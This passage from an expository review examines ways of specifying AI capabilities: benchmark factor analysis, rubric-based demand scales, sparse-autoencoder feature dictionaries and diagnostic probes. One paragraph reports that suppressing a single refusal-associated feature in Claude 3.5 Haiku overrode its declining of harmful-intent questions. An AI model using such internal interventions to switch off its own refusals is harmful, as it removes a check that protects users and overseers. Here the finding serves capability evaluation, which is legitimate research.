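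The number of factors varies considerably between studies. Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another group found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The studies used different models, tests and rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. If the method were uncovering a fixed set of abilities, we would expect more agreement.

### Model size and release date

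A strong common factor in benchmark scores can reflect something other than an ability, such as release date. Suppose bug repair and translation are unrelated inside every model, but developers improve both every year. If scores and release dates are measured in standard deviations, and a model's score on each benchmark is 0.9 times its release date plus an independent remainder, then the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A factor analysis of these scores will find one dominant factor, which is release date. Among models released on the same day, the scores would be uncorrelated.

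Size can have the same effect, since larger models do better on most tests. Kearns argues that the factors in earlier studies were often proxies for the number of weights. The largest factor in Burnell and colleagues' study, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Tests of people have no close equivalent, because there is no published figure for each person that predicts their results on almost everything.

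Kearns's remedy is a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its abilities and its abilities affect its scores, with room for error in the scores. He fitted it to results from a large public leaderboard, using the subtasks of a benchmark of difficult puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis of these results produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared and correlated with model size. When he subtracted from each score what size alone would predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. His own model had no such dominant factor and fitted the data better after accounting for its complexity. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a rival model that didn't allow for measurement error.

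Subtracting the part of the scores that model size predicts can remove too much, though. If larger models score higher because they reason better, that part includes real differences in reasoning. Kearns's full model avoids this mistake by letting size affect scores through the abilities. But the correlation of 0.48 that remains after a plain subtraction does not measure "true" ability free of contamination.

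Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did a similar study of recent models. Most of their developers don't publish model size, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 421 configurations on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work such as handling a bank customer's request or completing a job on a computer's command line. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything that the academic ones don't.

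Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Each of the twelve benchmarks was standardized to a variance of 1, so the total variance was 12. The largest component accounted for 9.53 of this and the next for 0.91. Random data of the same size would rarely produce a first component above 1.79 or a second above 1.57, so the usual rule is to keep only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared.

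Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that first factor. Zhu then removed the part of each score that rises in a straight line with release date and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below the threshold of 15 that Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu counted each base model only once, the drop was 24 points. So release date probably explains a good part of the first factor, but how much is unclear, and a general factor remains after the adjustment. Zhu also warns that release date is a proxy for everything that comes with newer models, including better data and training, so the adjustment removes real progress too.

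The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set. In a second test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their simple average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. The three factors explained 81%, with a typical error of 0.43. Release date and scale alone explained 46%.

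These figures come from ridge regression, a method that predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Another method based on weighted sums gave the same result. Two methods that use decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, gave the opposite result, with the average predicting better than the three factors. The tree methods made larger errors with either predictor, which is a reason to give them less weight, but Zhu's plan did not specify which method would decide. The gain from using the three factors was also no larger for the economic benchmarks than for the other eight.

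Zhu concludes that the benchmarks carry some information that a single index misses, but that the economic benchmarks don't form a separate ability. That seems right, and it means that a buyer choosing between two models with the same overall index can still learn something from their separate scores. But improving prediction by a few percentage points falls far short of identifying the abilities that make a model succeed.

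### What a factor leaves open

Even with perfect data, factor analysis would not say what the factors are. Take the coding and knowledge factors from the earlier example. Anyone can replace them with a general factor g, equal to half their sum, and a contrast h, equal to half their difference. Then coding is g + h and knowledge is g − h, and every prediction stays the same. In general, for any invertible matrix M:

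Lf = (LM)(M⁻¹f)

The same benchmark scores fit both a description with two specific abilities and one with a general ability plus a leaning toward one kind of task. Researchers choose between them using extra rules, such as preferring a table in which most loadings (the weights linking each benchmark to each factor) are close to zero. These rules make the table easier to read, but they aren't evidence that the factors exist in the network.

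In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, unrelated skills can produce a single dominant factor without any general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 such skills, all equally important, and each benchmark depends on 800 of them chosen at random. Two benchmarks will share about 640 skills, so their correlation will be about 640/800, or 0.8, which is almost exactly the average Zhu found. Factor analysis would then yield one factor, even though a complete description of a model would need 1,000 entries, one for each skill.

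The ADeLe Team also points out that factor analysis depends on differences between the systems in the sample, which may be the most damaging problem for anyone who wants a full list of abilities. If every model can write grammatical English, that ability explains none of the differences, and no factor will represent it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. This matters less for humans, whose abilities are fairly stable across generations, but developers replace AI models every few months, and each new generation can change the factors. A table of factors therefore describes how a particular group of models differed at a particular time, and leaves out much of what those models can do.

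### Eighteen written scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the items instead. They decide in advance which abilities matter and write a rubric for each, with a description and three examples for every level from 0 to 5 or above. A rater then uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability an item requires. This is probably the best attempt so far to specify AI capabilities by listing them, because it produces a short list in ordinary words and tests the list's predictive power.

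Of the eighteen scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and recognising which information is relevant, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person, because a model may pass a familiar item from memory and fail a long one through accumulated small mistakes. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale should mean that about a tenth as many people could meet the demand.

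The scheduling bug might get a 4 for recognising relevant information, because its cause is one setting among many files. It might get a 3 for logical reasoning and a 0 for knowledge of the natural sciences. These ratings would be the same whichever model attempted the task, which is an improvement on factor analysis, where adding new models to the sample can change the results for every model.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all eighteen scales, which made 289,944 ratings. They then ran 15 language models on the items. To find a model's level on one ability, they group items by how much of that ability they demand, and at each level they keep only items that demand no more than that of anything else. They plot the share of items the model gets right at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

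P(success at level d) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(d − a)))

The number s sets how steeply success falls as the demand d rises. The number a is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, which Zhou and colleagues take as its ability. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It should pass most items at level 3, about half at 4.3 and fewer at 5. Its eighteen ability scores make up its ability profile.

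An ability in this sense doesn't depend on the mix of items the way a score does. Llama got 62% right on the items used for that curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would lower its score to below 40%, but wouldn't change the share it gets right at each level or its ability of 4.3.

The ratings also show which abilities benchmarks require, and these often differ from the ones their makers say they test. A Chinese civil service exam that researchers use to test logical reasoning also requires a good deal of several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time contain almost no items where that reasoning is hard, so they can't separate good models from very good ones. The ADeLe Team later compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what they do measure. It gave nine a validity of 0%, and none got more than 40%.

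Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings' predictive power by training a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to forecast from an item's ratings whether a given model would pass it. They compared it with two less transparent predictors: a random forest that used a numerical summary of the item's words, and a smaller language model trained on the full text of the items.

They measured success with a statistic called AUROC. Take one item the model passed and one it failed, both at random. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the passed item the higher probability, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

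| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the trained language model, though they take far fewer resources to use once someone has made them. They do better on unfamiliar material. On new tasks, the probabilities based on them were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the language model.

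*Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026, and the ADeLe Team has given its figures for each model. For GPT-4o, AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, it was 0.85 and 0.81. The lowest figure on new tasks was 0.73, for a small Llama model. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by the company where some of the researchers worked, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. That number looks like the AUROC on familiar tasks, and it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct. The distinction matters because GPT-4o passed 71% of the items, so always predicting a pass would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

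### Adding up levels or requiring each one

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with a system that has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item that demands them at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0.

| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C | Ability D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 | +4 |

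If a system has to meet each demand separately, the two lists predict failure, because ability B falls short by two levels. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, as they do in the factor model, the system has 9 levels in total against a demand of 5 and should pass comfortably. The lists alone don't show which prediction is right.

Specialists in testing have long known that both patterns occur. If you can't hear a friend's voice at a noisy party, you can still recognise her by her face. But perfect eyesight won't help you read a letter in a language you don't know. Bug repair can follow either pattern. A model that knows little about time zones may still find the fault in the scheduling program if it can run the code with a January date and a July date and compare the results. If it can't run code, it could fail because of the same gap. So a profile doesn't include the right way to combine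 the levels, which depends on the item and the harness.

Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting directly from the ability profile, with a formula that covers the range between these two extremes:

S = ( (1/n) Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r )^(1/r), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

For each of n abilities, the function σ turns the difference between the system's level and the item's demand into a number between 0 and 1. The parameter r controls how the formula combines these numbers. When r is 1, the formula takes their ordinary average. As r falls, the lowest number counts for more, and at very negative values it almost entirely determines the result.

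In the example, the four numbers are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The lowest alone gives a 12% chance of success, and the ordinary average gives 67%. Zhou and colleagues got their best overall results on real items with r = 0.25, which gives 57% here, so their best setting slightly favours success on the item they use to illustrate a predictable failure. These percentages leave out the full formula's term for guessing. With eighteen abilities instead of four, a single shortfall would lower the result even less.

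This formula ranked items fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o, but the random forest was clearly better at 0.88. The gap was larger for o1, at 0.73 against 0.85. The forest never uses the ability profile. It learns from thousands of results how each model's success depends on the ratings, including any interactions between demands. The best predictions therefore come from the forest rather than the profile, which people can read, although Microsoft's summary describes the predictions as a comparison of a model's profile with a task's demands.

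That gives limited support to the view that the signs must be read jointly because the meaning of each depends on the others. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the forest with a plain weighted sum of the ratings, the average AUROC on new tasks only fell from 0.81 to 0.78, so most of the ratings' predictive power comes from their separate contributions. The exception is again o1, the most accurate model in the study. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.61 with the weighted sum and 0.71 with the forest. These data aren't enough to determine whether combinations of ratings matter more as models improve, since o1 also had the fewest failures for the predictors to learn from.

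### Choosing the scales and applying them

Good predictions don't show that the eighteen scales are the right ones. The forest's AUROC on new tasks was 0.78 with only six of the ratings, not far below the 0.81 it reached with all of them. It was still 0.70 with only an item's unusualness, length and guessability, none of which is an ability the item's author meant to test. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of scales is not that important, provided that researchers check which ones predict well. That is sensible advice for forecasting, but if several different lists predict about equally well, their success can't show that any one of them names the abilities a model actually has.

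The levels in a profile are also less separate than they appear. An item that demands level 4 natural science may also demand level 4 reasoning. If a model fails the item because of its reasoning, its measured natural science ability still falls. Items that demand only one ability are too rare to build the curves from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how demands occur together in their collection of items. Adding more copies of the same items would not change a model's measured natural science ability, but adding a different kind of natural science item might.

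The rubrics also need someone to apply them, and so would any instructions for applying them. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, with three people rating each item, and discussed ratings that differed by two or more levels. Their agreement averaged 0.83 before the discussion, on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. This is strong evidence that different raters understand the scales in roughly the same way, but weaker evidence that the ratings are correct, because some items were beyond the raters' expertise and future models will differ most on those items.

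The evidence on human forecasts so far is discouraging for anyone who favours joint reading and thinks a skilled person could predict better without any scales. Zhou and colleagues cite an online challenge in which people predicted only slightly better than chance whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly, and a study in which people who had seen some of large models' earlier answers overestimated how well the models would do. Neither tested experts who had spent weeks working with one model in their own field, so neither refutes the joint-reading view, but its defenders have yet to produce a result that matches the forest's.

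The comparison would also need different items. Zhou and colleagues included only tasks with an answer that another language model could check, which ruled out tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers. They then dropped about 12% of the remaining items because two automatic graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. These choices were reasonable for a first test of the method, since noisy grading would have hidden any pattern, but they also removed most of the work on which a skilled judge might have an advantage. Repairing the scheduling program would not have qualified, because many different repairs would be equally good.

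## Describing a capability by named internal features

An ability profile describes a model in terms that people chose before they looked at it, so it can predict well without naming anything the model uses. Some researchers instead break the network's internal activations into features, name each one, and try to identify which ones the model uses when, for example, it repairs a bug.

People design the procedure that trains a network, but not what the network learns from it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. A complete list of named features would close much of that gap and provide the enumerative view with a list drawn from the network itself.

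### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the activations at each layer form a row of 2,304 numbers. These are hard to interpret individually because one number can respond to several different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a single number that might respond to Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which means the network represents more features than the row has numbers, so features have to share numbers.

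A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this sharing. It learns a dictionary of n directions and rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + e

The directions d and the offset c are the same for every text. Each weight z shows how active a dictionary entry is on this particular text, and e is the error, the part of the activation that the sum misses. The autoencoder computes the weights from the activation:

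z = σ(Uh + b)

Training sets the numbers U and b, and σ turns most of the results into zero. Training makes the error small while limiting how many entries are active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Gemma 2 2B, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the sum at the word "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The autoencoder only produces numbered entries, so researchers name each one by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a language model what the passages have in common. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) gets its labels this way. Researchers can check a name by asking another model to use it to predict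 where the entry will be active.

The main dispute in this field is how often the entries that the autoencoder learned match the features that the original network represents.

### The argument for feature lists

The hope behind this work is that a list of the features active while a model repairs bugs specifies its competence at repairing bugs. The argument is that a network's competence is computed from features, the dictionary finds those features, and their names describe what they do.

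The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all the premises are true, because a list of active features leaves out how the network combines them. Two models might both represent the winter clock setting while reading the scheduling program, and only one might then edit the right line. Ability profiles had the same gap. A defender of the argument can fill it by adding the connections between features to the list, and researchers do try to trace these, but that only helps if the features are the right ones.

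### Two features in one number

The idea that competence is computed from features needs an account of what it is for a network to represent one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give a very small example that shows why this is hard. Suppose a layer has only one number, h, and has to represent two features: whether a text is about dates (f₁) and whether it is in French (f₂). Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores them with opposite signs:

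h = f₁ − f₂

A linear reader can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. The share of f₁'s variance that it can explain is the squared correlation between f₁ and h:

[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

The same holds for f₂, so the linear reader loses half of each feature's variance however rare the features are. A simple nonlinear reader does much better. It takes a positive h to mean dates and a negative h to mean French, and it goes wrong only on a French text about dates, where the two cancel out and h is 0. That happens with probability p², so the share it explains is:

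1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This comes to 89% if each feature is present in one text in ten, and 99% if each is present in one in a hundred.

A layer of a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if those features are rarely active together. This makes it reasonable to search for them with a very large dictionary. It also means that we can't say which features a layer contains until we specify which readout methods count and how much error is acceptable. If a linear probe fails to find a feature, the feature may still be present.

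### Features that curve

Some features may not lie along a single direction. Months form a cycle, with January following December. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found days of the week and months arranged in circles inside several language models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of one activation into another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer.

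A dictionary of single directions can represent a circle only in pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the autoencoders could keep improving slightly by adding dozens of entries, each active on a smaller arc. If the circle represented the days of the year, an entry might be accurately named "late March", but the name wouldn't tell a reader that the days form a circle. The extra entries also take up space that other features could use. In a simulation with one common curved feature among many ordinary ones, a dictionary of 100 million entries captured only 3 million features.

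Autoencoders may not keep adding arcs in practice. They stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and Michaud and colleagues don't claim to know which case real models resemble. The circles could also have another explanation, since researchers have produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a layer.

A model can represent a concept clearly and still be bad at using it. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, represents days and months internally as clear circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. This resembles Gilbert Ryle's example of a boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't play the game.

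### What the dictionary leaves out

If the dictionary found all the features, the error term would contain nothing that mattered. Shi and colleagues collected the published figures for what remains unexplained:

| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Share of the variance in activations that the dictionary reproduces | At least 65%, which leaves up to 35% |
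| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Share of variance missing with n entries | 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317) |
| An 18-layer model | Share of the traced influence from input to output that passes through error terms | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Share of prompts that the researchers felt they had explained satisfactorily | About a quarter |

These figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them or to say that "about a third" of a model is unexplained. The figure for the 18-layer model comes from a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. This tool has 10 million entries and imitates the computation between layers. In the formula for Gemma, the missing share is 22% at a million entries and never falls below 18.6%, but that floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone tested.

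The share of variance a dictionary misses is also a poor measure of how much competence it misses. In one experiment, researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into a small component, chosen for its influence on the model's output words, and a remainder. The small component held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for another concept's component, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A dictionary that misses 5% of the variance could therefore lose much more of importance than one that misses 35%. The loss was serious in at least one case, where performance collapsed after Marks and colleagues deleted the error terms from their account of a small model.

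### Whether the entries are the network's features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. They gave each autoencoder the right number of entries and the right number of active ones. Three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variance, yet one of these matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as is realistic, the first three designs recovered 7 to 9% and the fourth 43%, and nearly all the recovered features were common ones. If skill at bug repair depends on rarely used knowledge, a dictionary is more likely to miss that knowledge than knowledge the model uses often.

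A dictionary can also split one feature across several entries. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters and found that a random dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. The training objective can therefore favor a finer list of features even when the data contain no finer distinctions.

Absorption is harder to notice. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for the word "short". The model's activation on "short" contains s + t. A dictionary with entries s and t can reproduce this sum perfectly with two active entries, while one with entries s and s + t needs only one. Training penalizes activity, so it favours the second dictionary, in which the "begins with S" entry is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. In a bug repair, an entry named "handles dates" might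 stay inactive because a narrower entry for clock changes already includes the date direction, and someone reading the list of active entries would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the dates.

Here the meaning of an inactive entry depends on which other entries are active, much as the joint-reading view would predict. But once someone has found this dependence, they can write it down as a rule, so a list may still be possible.

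An autoencoder's settings also affect which features it finds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data in which 11 features were active on average, but let the autoencoder use only 5 dictionary entries at a time. The dictionary it learned had an error of 2.73, while the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so training moved away from the true features. They think most autoencoders in common use have too strict a limit.

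A dictionary's entries can change with its size and with the random numbers from which training starts. The evidence on random starts is mixed. In one test, 94% of the entries from one run had a close match in another. Another study found that the entries that recurred carried most of the useful signal, and that the unstable ones often represented the same small region of the activations in different ways. Some of the instability may therefore come from runs dividing the same region differently.

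### Whether the names say what the features do

A convincing name for a direction in a network doesn't show that the network uses that direction. Annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated random directions in the language model BERT and found a pattern in 82% of cases. They found one in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and in 14% for random sets of sentences.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with automated scores. They fixed some parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions within about 37 degrees of their random starting points, and trained the rest. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were close to those of full training:

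| Test | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an entry's activity from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known concept from an entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These dictionaries had still learned something. A direction that has turned by 37 degrees has 36% of its squared length outside its original line, and the parts that weren't fixed were trained as usual. On a different test, using a small task whose workings researchers already understood, fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these three tests to validate a dictionary than against dictionaries themselves.

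Names may also be too broad. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling those that activate an entry, then checked whether the entry responded to them. Of 1,347 entries with high interpretability scores, only 82 (6%) responded to half of the new passages or fewer, though the researchers had already excluded most of the entries they sampled, including rare ones. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate an entry as indistinguishable from its real examples. On average, entries in larger dictionaries responded to a smaller share of the new passages.

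The nearest test to bug repair is Tahimic and Cheng's search of all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B for features that predict whether the model is about to write a correct program. Their best error detector caught 98.5% of the incorrect programs, and 70% of the programs it flagged were incorrect. They call this reliable, but the detector's AUROC was about 0.6, not far above chance, and a detector can catch almost every error by flagging almost every program. The best feature for predicting correct programs responded mainly to formatting.

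Adding a direction associated with correct code to the model's activations fixed 4% of the incorrect programs and broke 15% of the correct ones. Removing the direction broke 84% of the correct programs, compared with 19% for an unrelated direction. After the removal, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The direction clearly matters for writing code, but the label "correct code" doesn't describe it well.

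### Six levels of claim

Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. Shi and colleagues separate six levels, shown here for a feature that represents the winter clock setting:

| Level | Claim about the feature |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the clock setting |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of reader can recover it to a stated accuracy |
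| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the network's own direction for it |
| 4. Substitution | The model behaves the same when the dictionary's version replaces the activation |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes the repair in the expected way |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts what happens in new cases and under new changes |

A claim at one level doesn't necessarily imply those below it. A replacement can preserve behaviour without using the network's own features, and in some studies it matches the original model exactly only because the researchers added the error terms back.

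A specification of competence needs level 6 because its purpose is to predict how a model will do on work nobody has given it yet, and none of the other levels guarantees that. It needs level 6 for all the features and connections that matter to bug repair, since a faithful account of the clock setting alone isn't enough to predict whether the model will break something else while fixing it.

Direct tests at this level are rare, and early results are weak. In a preliminary study from May 2026, a language model had to work out which of several similar entries would steer a model's output in a given way. Given only the examples that activate each entry, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Adding the entries' top output words and their connections to later entries improved the score to 0.355. Connections carry information that names lack, but not yet enough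 for reliable prediction.

### What defenders can point to

Local explanations have passed some demanding tests. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the answer, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then read descriptions of the 67 dictionary entries that contributed to its output and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this raised accuracy on the group with the worst results from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random entries left it at 24%. The descriptions were good enough for the person to choose correctly which entries to remove, although that person knew what kind of bias to look for.

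Features can also help to separate capability from performance. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%. Even without a complete list of features, such evidence can help an evaluator tell whether a model can't do something or declines to.

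In a comparison on 500 concepts that researchers had already named, simpler methods trained on labelled examples detected the concepts better than feature dictionaries did. The advantage of dictionaries is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. *Uncovering Competency Gaps* uses them this way to find weak spots in models and missing topics in benchmarks.

The most ambitious defence, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026), assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from one fixed set. The paper proves that if the texts are varied enough, this set is unique in the sense that any smaller set that works equally well needs at least twice as many features to describe some texts. It compares this to vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for both, but would then need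 a clumsy combination of words to describe a tree in a field.

From the same assumption they derive a "recovery principle", on which larger dictionaries find more and more of these atomic features, starting with the most common. The dictionary must allow about the right number of active entries. This leads to predictions that run against the usual view of dictionaries as unstable, and Peng and colleagues tested them with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries:

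- Entries in a small dictionary should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share entries. Between 26% and 59% matched, against at most 15% for a standard statistical method.
- Broad features that split should return. An entry for words beginning with "a" responded to 96% of "ab" words in the smallest dictionary, 24% in one of 2,048 entries and 95% in the largest.

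The broad feature didn't disappear at all when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries as the largest ones. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about strict limits and suggests some of the splitting is avoidable.

These results support a theory that could easily have failed. But both models tested were embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search and can't write text or repair code. About 30% of the directions in the smaller dictionaries did not persist. An entry that keeps reappearing is evidence of identification (level 3), but doesn't show whether the network uses that entry or what for.

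### Incomplete so far or impossible to complete

Today's feature lists are incomplete, but that is weak evidence that no list could be complete. Most of the failures come from the method used to find features, not from the network itself. The penalty on activity causes absorption even when two features are perfectly separate, and a newer design that trains small dictionaries inside larger ones reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on a spelling task. Dictionaries of single directions represent curved features poorly, so researchers are trying dictionaries of small multi-dimensional blocks. Nobody has shown that the 18.6% floor follows from a general property of networks.

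A better reason for doubt is that a complete list of features might be too long to be useful. In one study of a language model doing addition, each sum had its own dictionary entry, as in a lookup table. A list of these entries might cover every sum the researchers tried, but it would be no shorter than a list of the sums, and it would leave the next sum undetermined, as in Kripke's sceptical argument. If the features involved in bug repair are equally specific, naming them won't give anyone a description they can understand.

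One way to test the enumerative view is to see whether the list of parts stops growing when more are allowed. Researchers applied a recent method, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations, to a language model of about 67 million parameters. They allowed between half and four times their standard number of parts, and the method consistently used roughly 6,500 to 7,000. In dictionaries for the same model, the number of entries in use grew as the dictionaries were made larger. The enumerative view needs a stable count, but the researchers could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal drastically changed the model's output. The model is also tiny by current standards, and there is no comparable count for one that can repair a scheduling program.

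## What diagnostic probes show about competence

Researchers train a probe to detect a property they have chosen in advance, such as "this line of code contains a fault", whereas they have to name a sparse autoencoder's features after training it. The property can also be whether the model is about to succeed at a task. If probes could predict success reliably for every kind of task, a set of them might specify what the model can do.

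### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe makes its prediction ŷ from an activation h with this formula:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Training sets the numbers W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability. For a yes-or-no property, researchers often use a simpler version that needs only averages:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ₁ is the average activation on examples that have the property, μ₀ is the average on examples that lack it, and μ is the midpoint between the two.

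Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Faulty lines of code average (4, 1) and sound lines average (0, 4), so the difference between the averages, w, is (4, −3), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2, 2.5). A new line with the activation (3, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, −0.5). Its score is (4 + 1.5) / 5 = 1.1, which is positive, so the probe classifies the line as faulty.

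The researcher then tests the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. With software, a probe could simply recognise a project it has seen before, so *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), a study of models working on programming tasks, never puts attempts at the same task in both the training and test data. It also retrains each probe on shuffled labels. If a probe did well on those too, its accuracy would come from the probe rather than the model.

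### Four claims that a probe might support

Suppose a probe detects with 95% accuracy whether the code a model is reading wrongly applies winter time all year. People might conclude that the activations contain this information, that it is easy to read out, that the model uses it, or that the model can reliably fix such bugs. The first three are among the levels of claim that Shi and colleagues separate for features, while the last is about a capability.

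The claim that information is present in a model's activations is very weak. If the activations preserve everything the model has read, then anything that follows from the text can be computed from them, just as the factors 89 and 97 can be computed from 8,633. A powerful enough probe could do this computation itself, so researchers prefer simple probes, whose success suggests that the model has already done most of it.

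A model can fail a task even when the information it needs is easy to read from its activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes models answering yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, using evidence in the prompt that may contradict common sense. A probe recovered the right answer from the activations about 97% of the time, while the model itself, using the same activations, was right only about half the time. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe found the right answer in 74% of the trials that a model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

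On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, these models might still have the capability if some other way of asking would make them answer correctly. A probe result like this is a good reason to look for such a way of asking, but it doesn't show that one exists.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags, which a probe can learn only by memorising each word's tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

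| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
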